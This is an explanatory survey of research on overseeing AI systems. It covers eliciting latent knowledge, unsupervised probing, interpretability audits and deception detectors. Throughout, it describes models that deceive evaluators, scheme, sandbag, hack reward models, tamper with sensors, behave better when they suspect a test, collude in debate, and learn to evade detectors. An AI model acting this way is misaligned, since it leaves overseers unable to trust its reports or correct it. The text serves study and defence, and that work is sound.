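A debate judge and a person reading an AI critic's critiques both depend on what AI systems show them. Some researchers have instead tried to get directly at latent knowledge, which is information that a model has and uses internally but may not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem and was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Because this research seeks information that a model's answers may leave out, it can seem to bypass human feedback altogether.

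### A vault, a camera and a reporter

The main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The AI system that runs it contains a predictor, a model that uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions that score well. This is close to the RLHF loop, with a search in place of policy training.

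Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. The simulated robotic hand exploited the same weakness by only seeming to grasp an object. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

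But the predictor must have taken the theft into account, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. ARC proposes adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", a person can reject the plan without understanding the trick.

People cannot reliably label the cases that matter most, so the obvious way to train the reporter is on easier ones. In these cases, a weak AI system operates the vault, and any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough for people to notice. The reporter learns to match people's answers. Developers hope it will keep answering truthfully when the AI system's plans become harder to follow.

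### Two reporters with the same training loss

This training could produce two different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have variables for what occupies each point in space.

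A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To locate the diamond, it checks which points contain diamond. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and reports what a person would believe after seeing them.

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator | Labeled in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
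| A robber takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A robber takes it after rigging the camera | It is there | "No" | "Yes" | No |

If people label 1,000 cases like those in the first two rows without making a mistake, both reporters match every label and have a loss of zero, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If people get five labels wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still has a loss of zero, while the direct translator is penalized for its five correct answers.

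Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling mistakes aside because they see promising ways to reduce them. For example, an AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and the loss could penalize an answer only when a person finds another one clearly better. The harder problem is that even perfect labels don't determine which of the two reporters training will produce.

### Why better evaluators might not be enough

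ARC tests ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation in which that method would fail. The situation has to be plausible but need not be likely, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case.

The builder might first have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

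Next, the builder tries to expand what people understand through debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these methods succeed in training AI assistants that do research and explain the results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. With that help, people could operate the vault in ways they could never have devised alone, and label the results correctly.

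The breaker replies that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". The predictor got its knowledge through gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment that trains a neural network, while people and their assistants learn by proposing ideas, running experiments and weighing arguments. The two processes may need very different amounts of computing power to learn the same thing. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might need much more computing power to train.

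ARC wants a solution that costs only slightly more than training the unsafe system, so that developers have little economic reason to skip it. On that budget, the assistants may never learn everything the predictor knows, and even honest assistants cannot explain what they have not learned. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the budget allows. Its answers to every training question would look correct to people and their assistants, but it would miss tampering that even this person could not understand.

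The counterexample shows a possibility that better evaluation alone does not rule out. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that someone might defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *ELK prize results* adds that simulating well-assisted people might be too slow or complex for training to favor, or might give the right answer to every question. ARC would not rely on either without a new argument. The objection also depends heavily on the cost of oversight, so it is weaker if developers are willing to spend far more.

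Another proposal, imitative generalization, searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the picture that predicts best might not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the video very well and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

### Choosing a reporter by something other than its answers

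If labels cannot separate the two reporters, developers need another reason to prefer the direct translator. They could favor the simpler reporter, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translating from a large enough predictor could be more complicated than simulating a person.

They could also favor reporters that answer early in the predictor's computation. A direct translator can say "no" once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, while a human simulator has to wait for the predicted video. The breaker's counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear what people will believe before it is clear whether the diamond will be stolen, so the fastest reporter would answer "yes" at that point.

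In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions. A prize meant that a proposal had overcome the counterexamples ARC had published so far, not that it had solved the problem.

One winning proposal held that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a robber might commit a series of thefts, putting a false picture in front of the camera faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames. A human simulator then changes its answer, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. ARC replied that similar situations may not look similar inside the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect.

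Other entrants suggested training on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. ARC objected that the model might learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but can still be fooled. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method, in which developers train a language model under oversight of varying quality, then ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection seems to apply here too, because the training data contain no ideal evaluator.

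### The case for assisted evaluation at moderate levels of ability

Christiano and colleagues describe two reasons people give for optimism. One is that the problem will turn out to be easy, perhaps because a reporter trained on simple questions will also answer hard ones honestly. The other is that developers can put it off, as in Leike's plan, by using debate or recursive reward modeling to train weaker AI systems that then help solve alignment.

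This is a strong reply for moderately superhuman systems. ARC's counterexample requires a system that exploits facts people cannot grasp even with honest expert help, and a moderately superhuman system may know few such facts that matter. Christiano and colleagues' practical advice also relies on assisted evaluation. If they had to oversee a powerful system at short notice, they would push debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as far as possible. They would also train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any reported tampering.

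They worry that a method that works at human level might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to develop another. The DeepMind debate experiments give this concern some support, since only by checking the answer key could researchers tell when training against the AI judge alone had begun to lower accuracy. Developers who rely on assisted evaluation need a way to tell when a system has outgrown it, and the evaluation itself may not provide one. However, ARC's alternative was far from certain to work. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible at all.

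### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels encourage a model to imitate people, one response is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average for all "Yes" statements from one and the average for all "No" statements from the other. Otherwise the most obvious difference would be the last word. A simple probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes

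loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second is small when the probe confidently rejects at least one statement. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
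| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reach zero loss by answering 50% to everything if the second term were missing, or by calling every statement false if the first were missing. Even with both terms, a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, as the last two rows show. Burns and colleagues chose between the two by accuracy on the test questions, and they also described a way to choose that in principle needs no labels.

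CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The more interesting test for latent knowledge began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 83.8% on the same misleading prompts, so the information was still in the model when its answers got worse.

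### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

The case for CCS assumed that few features of a model's activations besides truth would be this consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed". A probe that sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every banana question, and the reverse for every shed question, has zero loss without having learned anything about which answers are correct.

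The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They ran the banana test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using movie reviews that it had to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly.

They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict what Alice thought of a review and ignored the review itself. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers to new questions about companies, though they did well on other topics.

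The researchers admit that a probe in the first Alice test may only have detected whether two words matched. But if a model represents the beliefs of Alice or a human evaluator, those beliefs will be about as consistent as the truth. A method that avoids human labels could therefore still find what people think instead of what is true, which is the human simulator problem again. Probes trained on correct labels did well in all of these experiments, but people may not have correct labels for a superhuman system.

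*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar pairs of activations and subtracting the average within each group, so that a distracting feature has less influence on the probe. Later tests suggest that distracting features are not the only problem.

### Unsupervised methods in 2025 and 2026

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose co-authors include Burns and Leike, searched for consistent labels instead of a consistent direction in the activations. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with about eight examples and random labels, then labels others one at a time. It looks for labels with a high score on

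U = α × predictability − contradictions

where predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. Two different answers to a math problem cannot both be right, for example, so calling both correct counts as a contradiction. The method needs only the model's output probabilities.

Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for judging math solutions and recognizing common misconceptions. In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while the method was right about 80% of the time, matching training on the true answers. This is some evidence that the method can elicit an ability from a model that training on human labels would have hidden.

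*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of unsupervised elicitation methods are too easy. It tests CCS, several other probes and a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that takes less compute on less convenient data. Nearly every method sorted political statements by political leaning instead of factual correctness. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two math solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

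Methods also struggled when the training data was unbalanced. Developers looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, and methods trained on such data generally did poorly at recognizing the malicious ones. Many methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. No method reliably handled any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they cannot check the answers.

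Researchers also disagree about how often they need to look inside a model. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid. It answered "yes" every time. An internal probe trained on labeled examples reached an AUC of 0.96, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.89, so much of what the probe detected was also available in the output. The model was too biased toward "yes", and moving the cutoff for this difference raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model 13 times larger, the probe's advantage almost disappeared.

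That model had no reason to hide anything. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), researchers prompted a model to give answers it could recognize as false. As the model stated these answers more confidently, the AUC of a detector that used only its output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUC of one that read its activations stayed near 0.95. But in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that methods without internal access worked best on all three kinds of model they had trained to deny knowing something. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden answer, which ARC's vault operators would not.

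### How much human feedback remains

| | ARC's reporter | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The predictor's internal computation | Activations | Output probabilities |
| Labels from people | Answers to every training question | None, except to settle which side means "true" | None |
| What people still choose | The questions, and which plans are acceptable | The questions | The concept to look for and the rules of consistency |
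| Use of the result | Helps people judge plans | Answers questions | Labels for a reward model |

ARC's proposal still relies on human feedback. In the baseline method, the reporter is trained to match people's answers, and its reports then help people judge plans for the vault. Christiano and colleagues also sketch a longer plan in which assisted people use a reporter to score predicted futures. Developers then fit a reward model to those scores and use it to train an AI system. This plan keeps RLHF's evaluator, reward model and policy training. Like recursive reward modeling, it mainly changes what the evaluator sees.

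The larger difference is how developers choose the helper. Recursive reward modeling rewards an assistant when people judge its help to be good, so a human simulator could earn full reward. ARC wants training to favor the direct translator even when it gives the same answers as the simulator, which requires some test of how the reporter arrives at its answers.

Internal Coherence Maximization removes more human judgement, but its inventors still used its labels in the RLHF pipeline. They labelled 5,000 pairs of answers with it, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same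 method to moral judgements. Its reward model was 71–75% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels, and was also used for reinforcement learning.

These reward models still depend on people to name the quality they want, such as being helpful, harmless and honest. The model must also have learned that quality already. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, their method did no better than guessing. It probably succeeded with helpfulness largely because the model had learned from human writing what people value.

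Optimization can also exploit errors in elicited knowledge, as it does with ordinary reward models. A vault that searches through enough plans will tend to find ones on which its reporter is wrong, just as best-of-n sampling found answers that Gao and colleagues' proxy models overrated. The Claude experiment did train a policy against elicited labels, but another reward model graded the results, so any mistake shared by the labels and the grader would have gone unnoticed.

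## Interpretability: judging a model by its internal computation

An evaluator who never misjudged an answer could still know little about why the model gave it. Suppose one model helps users because helping is its goal, and another helps because it has worked out that developers retrain unhelpful models. If both give the same answers in training, they earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning does not favor the first. The models may behave very differently once the second no longer expects retraining. Interpretability researchers could in principle tell them apart by studying each network's internal computation as well as its answers.

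### Good behavior for the wrong reasons

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger separates two questions: whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective (outer alignment), and whether training produces a model that pursues that objective (inner alignment). Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling mainly improve the objective, and Hubinger thought most earlier writing about them had neglected inner alignment.

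Inner alignment can fail because a model learns a proxy, a goal that correlated with the objective during training. It can also fail because the model is deceptively aligned, meaning it pursues the objective only so that developers won't change its real goal. Hubinger found it plausible that people inspecting a finished model could catch a proxy, but he doubted they would catch deception, since a deceptive model might actively work against their tools.

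In 2018, Leike and colleagues described part of this problem as the reward-result gap, the difference between the reward model and the reward an agent's behavior suggests it is pursuing. For example, an agent may explore too little to learn what a correct reward model would reward.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made this objection in 2024, arguing that the main danger comes from models that score highly in training but behave badly elsewhere. The score is usually some form of human approval, which bad models can also earn. A sycophantic reward hacker earns it by misleading the evaluator, while a scheming model earns it by behaving well until it sees an opportunity to do otherwise. Debate or an AI critic might expose the sycophantic model, because its outputs are already bad in ways people miss, but the scheming model may not have produced a bad output yet.

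Even extensive testing can miss rare bad behavior. If a model misbehaves in one case out of 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The chance is lower if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

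None of this shows that training produces deceptive models. In his 2023 defense of RLHF, Christiano treated whether it does as an open empirical question. He wanted researchers to create small, controlled examples of models that turn against their overseers, so that people could study the problem instead of arguing about it. Marks agreed that the bad models he described were hypothetical. But he thought the arguments that training won't produce them were "far from airtight", and he guessed that there is a 5–10% chance of existential catastrophe from sycophantic reward hackers alone.

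### Classifiers that give the same answers

Marks describes most oversight methods as getting models to produce different outputs and then working out which is better. Debate helps by adding justifications, and other methods have a model break its work into steps that people can check. For cases where the outputs don't help, Marks proposed "cognition-based oversight", which means checking whether a model computes its answers in the way developers intended.

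To make this precise, Marks turned to classifiers, models that only sort inputs into categories. Let D be all the inputs that matter and Dₐ the ambiguous ones, on which two classifiers always agree:

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in Dₐ

The problem is to work out which classifier is more accurate on D. Researchers may look at the classifiers' internal activations, but they get no labels for inputs where the two disagree. In the harder version, they don't even see those inputs.

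Marks and colleagues built a simple case from short biographies. In the training set every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that learned gender would look exactly like one that learned profession:

| Biography | Answer based on profession | Answer based on gender | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | Professor | Professor | Yes |
| Female nurse | Nurse | Nurse | Yes |
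| Female professor | Professor | Nurse | No |
| Male nurse | Nurse | Professor | No |

On a balanced test set containing all four groups, a classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. More labels for the same biographies could not have revealed the mistake, because every label was already correct.

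Individual activations are hard to interpret, so the team used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that learn to rewrite a list of activations h as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction in the model's activations, each f measures how active the corresponding feature is on the current text, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the autoencoder for inaccurate sums and for using many features at once, so only a few are active on any one text. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognize.

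The team then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers. Removing a feature changes the classifier's score by roughly the feature's activity times the score's sensitivity to that feature. For example, if the activity is 2 and the sensitivity is 0.3, removing the feature lowers the score by about 0.6. This estimate avoids rerunning the model separately for each feature. The team kept the 67 features with the largest estimated contributions, looked at the texts that activated them, and judged that 55 were related to gender.

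That showed that the classifier had learned the wrong thing. The team set the 55 features to zero, and accuracy on profession rose to 89%. After they retrained the final layer on the same one-sided biographies, it reached 93%, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on the balanced set.

The experiment still depended on human judgement, because someone had to know that gender was irrelevant to the task and decide what each of the 67 features meant. Like RLHF, it used a human evaluator, but it showed them features instead of answers. The team edited the classifier directly, without a reward model. A single decision about a feature changed how the classifier treated every later biography, so this was highly leveraged feedback in Leike and colleagues' sense.

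One reader objected that the autoencoders had learned from a large collection of ordinary text, which surely mentions male nurses and female professors, so the method might have relied on the cases it was supposed to do without. Marks replied that people could have recognized a feature for female pronouns from the one-sided biographies alone. Those biographies would not have let them rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when the pronouns refer to a nurse, but he said it would be odd for a model to learn one. He accepted that such ambiguities could become serious in larger models with subtler behavior.

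### What a feature means

A deeper problem, which Marks raised himself, is that people interpret a feature by looking at which inputs activate it and which outputs it makes more likely. A method meant to avoid judging a model by its behavior therefore still relies on the behavior of the model's parts. This did no harm in the biography experiment, because a feature that responds to "she" and "her" is easy to understand.

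The central case of ARC's report on latent knowledge is much harder. A classifier that tracks what people would believe might contain a feature for "true according to smart humans". That feature would differ from a feature for "true" only on statements people get wrong, and people can't reliably label those. Marks expected the interpretation step to fail completely here. There might still be indirect clues. One reader pointed out that a classifier would look suspicious if it estimated how clever the questioner was before deciding whether a claim was true.

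Marks hoped to understand features by their role inside the network, tracing which other features affect them and which ones they affect. He and his co-authors automatically cataloged thousands of these circuits, but he called that work slapdash, and nobody yet knew whether the catalog would help interpret a given feature.

Marks also suggested choosing problems in which the bad model has to compute something obviously suspicious. In ARC's vault, a classifier that only predicts whether the sensors will report a diamond depends on the cameras every time it answers, while one that tracks the diamond itself does not need to. Researchers would only have to detect this dependence, not distinguish truth from belief. If interpretability tools could not do even that, Marks worried that it would be hard to make them useful elsewhere.

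### Inspection inside debate and amplification

Marks noticed that people were often surprised when he connected interpretability with scalable oversight. Many of them treated oversight and the detection of deceptive models as separate fields and put interpretability in the second. He considered ARC's problem to be centrally about oversight. Another researcher replied that the term should cover only judging what a model did in a particular case, not predicting what it would do in other cases, and Marks mostly agreed. People can use readings of a model's internals for either purpose, to see that an answer is misleading or to recognize that a model with no recorded failures may fail later.

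The 2018 papers that proposed debate and recursive reward modeling allowed for inspecting a model's internal computation but did not require it. Leike and colleagues included interpreting an agent's internal computation among the assistant's jobs in recursive reward modeling, and gave a network's activations as an example of something too complex for people to evaluate alone. They also warned that people might struggle to give feedback on a model's reasoning if the model was not very interpretable. Irving and colleagues suggested that two debaters could share activations.

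*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* made inspection part of each method:

| Method | Who inspects the model | What happens with the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling, without recursion | A person without help from the model | They become further feedback on the reward model and the agent |
| Amplification with periodic checks | A person helped by an earlier version of the model | Developers fix the problem or try another approach |
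| Amplification or recursive reward modeling with continuous checks | A person helped by the current model | They become a penalty during training |
| Debate | The opposing debater | They become evidence for the judge |

For amplification with continuous checks, the training loss has the form

loss = imitation loss + λ × P(catastrophe)

where the assisted person estimates the probability of catastrophe and λ sets how much it counts. If λ is 10, raising that estimate from 1% to 3% adds 0.2 to the loss. This penalty is a human-derived signal, like the reward in RLHF, but part of what the person judges is the computation behind an answer.

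Amplification gives the inspector an advantage, because a person with several copies of a model should be more capable than one copy. Hubinger was not sure this would be enough, since deception might be easier to hide than to find. He therefore suggested checking for myopia, a simpler property that would rule deception out. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what the assisted person would say, and ignores the consequences, so it has no reason to behave well now in order to do something else later. But amplification would be of little practical use if its models were too opaque to pass any such check.

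Inspection is harder to combine with debate. The second debater may have to defend an answer it doesn't believe, so developers can't just forbid all deception. The debaters also have to learn to recognize deception in a model's internal computation, and the obvious way to teach them is to produce deceptive models, which developers are trying to avoid.

Critics of debate make the more basic objection that access to an opponent's activations lets a debater expose deception but doesn't necessarily give it a motive to do so. If two copies of a model share a hidden goal, each may prefer not to expose the other. Developers could guarantee that debaters try their best to expose each other only if they had already solved much of the alignment problem. Defenders answer that the incentive to win may be strong enough in practice, and that debate only has to work until AI systems can help align their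 successors. Critics reply that nobody knows how to tell when debate is about to stop working.

### Internal readings as evidence

Anthropic now uses readings of a model's internal computation when it audits new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (forum contributor cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews a transcript of the model's behavior, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. For evaluation awareness, a score of 6 or more means the readings link the model's belief that it is being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

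This is much like the assisted evaluation Leike and colleagues had in mind, with readings of the model's internals as the assistance. The figure is lower than AISI's 96% at least partly because it measures something narrower. A model can consider that it might be in a test without this changing what it does.

As cheema complains, Anthropic said little about how the model's belief that it was being tested changed its behavior. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If the belief changes only trivial choices, the 43% matters much less. The score can't show which is true, because it doesn't measure how the model would have acted if it had thought the situation was real.

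Auditors can also train a model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nearly 700 models to have known peculiarities. One downplayed fire risks, for example, and another added errors when asked to fix spelling. The team then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these models describe its peculiarity when asked. To discourage reports of made-up peculiarities, they had an AI judge score the adapter's reports on further models, then trained the adapter to favor accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

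This resembles the training of ARC's reporter, but the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the behaviors, just as bugs were planted to train CriticGPT. The final step closely resembles RLHF, but it uses an AI judge and trains directly on comparisons.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models that each have one of 14 worrying behaviors and were trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that read internal activations. A developer who did not know the answer would still have to find the right guess among the ten.

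The adapter was less successful with a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 biased behaviors but never the goal behind them, which was to score well with the reward model. The inner-alignment objection is about goals of this kind. A developer who saw only the 16 behaviors might train them away and leave the goal in place.

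Another test used two models that AISI had trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on some tasks. In AISI's original study, none of the ten detection methods, some of which read activations, could reliably identify such models. The adapter reported sandbagging in 33% of its answers about these two models, compared with about 16% for models that did not sandbag. A single report of sandbagging is therefore weak evidence, though developers could ask many times and compare the rate with that of models they trust. The adapter could not identify when the two models sandbagged, and it tended to invent peculiarities when the team applied it to a model that had none.

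Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out knowledge the models already have, because even a very small change to the weights worked fairly well. But the model still reports that knowledge by writing an answer. Under a strict division between behavior and internal computation, that answer is behavior, and someone has to decide whether to believe it.

All of these tests used behaviors that researchers had introduced on purpose, which may be easier to detect than behaviors that emerge in ordinary training. The probe failed on Wen, Zhong and colleagues' approval-trained models after a similar one had worked on a deliberately corrupted model, which is consistent with this.

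### Training against the detector

Developers can use a detector that examines a model's internal computation to decide whether to release the model, or they can use the detector's readings as a reward in training. Like any other score used as a reward, the readings can improve without the model improving. If developers penalize the model when the detector finds deceptive reasoning, training can remove the penalty by eliminating that reasoning or by leading the model to represent it in a form the detector misses.

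An invented example shows how much depends on which change is more common. Suppose 20 out of 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and a detector flags 80% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones. Developers could throw away every flagged model. They could also retrain flagged models until the detector passes them. Suppose that retraining makes half of the flagged deceptive models honest and teaches the other half to evade the detector:

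| | Discard flagged models | Retrain flagged models |
|---|---|---|
| Honest models left | 76 | 88 |
| Deceptive models left | 4 | 12 |
| Deceptive share | 5% | 12% |

Retraining is better than doing nothing, but in this example it leaves a smaller share of deceptive models than discarding does only if fewer than one in sixteen of the flagged deceptive models learn to evade the detector. The detector also can't find any of the 12 deceptive models that remain. Discarding is expensive, though, because developers lose 20 training runs, four of which had produced honest models.

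Starting over leaves the detector as reliable as before if each new run is independent of the last. The first model to pass would still have a 5% chance of being deceptive. The risk grows when developers repeatedly adjust the training and keep the changes that get models past the detector. They are then optimizing against the detector, though more slowly than reinforcement learning would.

Hubinger saw a reason to accept the risk. Inspection may come too late to catch a model that is already deceptive, whereas checks during training might prevent deception from developing. This could succeed if the detector finds the first traces of deception before the model has learned to hide them. Developers could also keep a second detector out of training and use it only for the final check, much as Gao and colleagues used their "gold" model. The second detector would help only if it did not miss the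 same things as the first.

How fast a detector degrades probably depends on how training uses it. If the penalty adjusts the model's activations directly, training can move them to wherever the detector responds less. If the detector's reading is only added to the reward, the model has to find an evasion by trial and error. Policies trained this way still learned tricks such as impersonating the judge, so the indirect method gives only limited protection. The detector in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* held up under an easier test, because the researchers only prompted the model to give false answers and did not train it to evade the detector.

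### Evidence that people would act on

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, argues in the post *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that even accurate internal evidence will rarely convince people on its own. Suppose a well-tested reporter indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. If people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation, Redwood Research doubts that they would withdraw a valuable product. The same applies to a probe that gives a suspicious reading when researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape.

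This is a prediction about people and institutions, and no experiment supports it directly, but the reaction to Anthropic's audit fits it fairly well. Anthropic published a score based on internal readings, and cheema asked what difference the belief had made to the model's behavior.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for readings of a model's internal computation. They could lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, and that behavior would then be the evidence. Researchers would have to limit their search, because a determined enough search might make any model look misaligned. Readings could also help debaters explain why an action is harmful, and help show whether a model that sabotaged research did so on purpose.

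Readings that persuade only a few people can also matter. Engineers who suspect that their model is misaligned can give it less freedom and test their countermeasures on it. A company could also commit in advance to respond to certain readings, perhaps through a legally binding contract. People would then argue about the detector before a product was at stake, but the company would have to trust the detector before it had ever detected a misaligned model.

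Opinions differ on how much to expect from interpretability. In 2024 Marks thought that if a lab were going to release a superintelligent system in 12 months, anyone who wanted to reduce the danger through interpretability should spend the year refining and scaling up his approach from the biography experiment. He was comparing it with other interpretability methods, not with debate or better testing. Redwood Research is less enthusiastic about internal methods that don't lead to observable bad behavior. It wants detectors either to find such behavior or to be cheap enough to run, and robust enough, for developers to test countermeasures against them repeatedly.

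Behavioral evidence may also become harder to get. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This makes internal readings more valuable to a developer who already trusts them, but no more convincing to anyone else.

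Redwood Research also argues that a good debate can extend the range of harmful actions that people can understand. Beyond that range, a misaligned system could do harm without leaving evidence that people would accept, even if a detector had correctly identified its intentions. The exception would be a world in which AI systems make the important decisions, since they might accept evidence that people could not follow.
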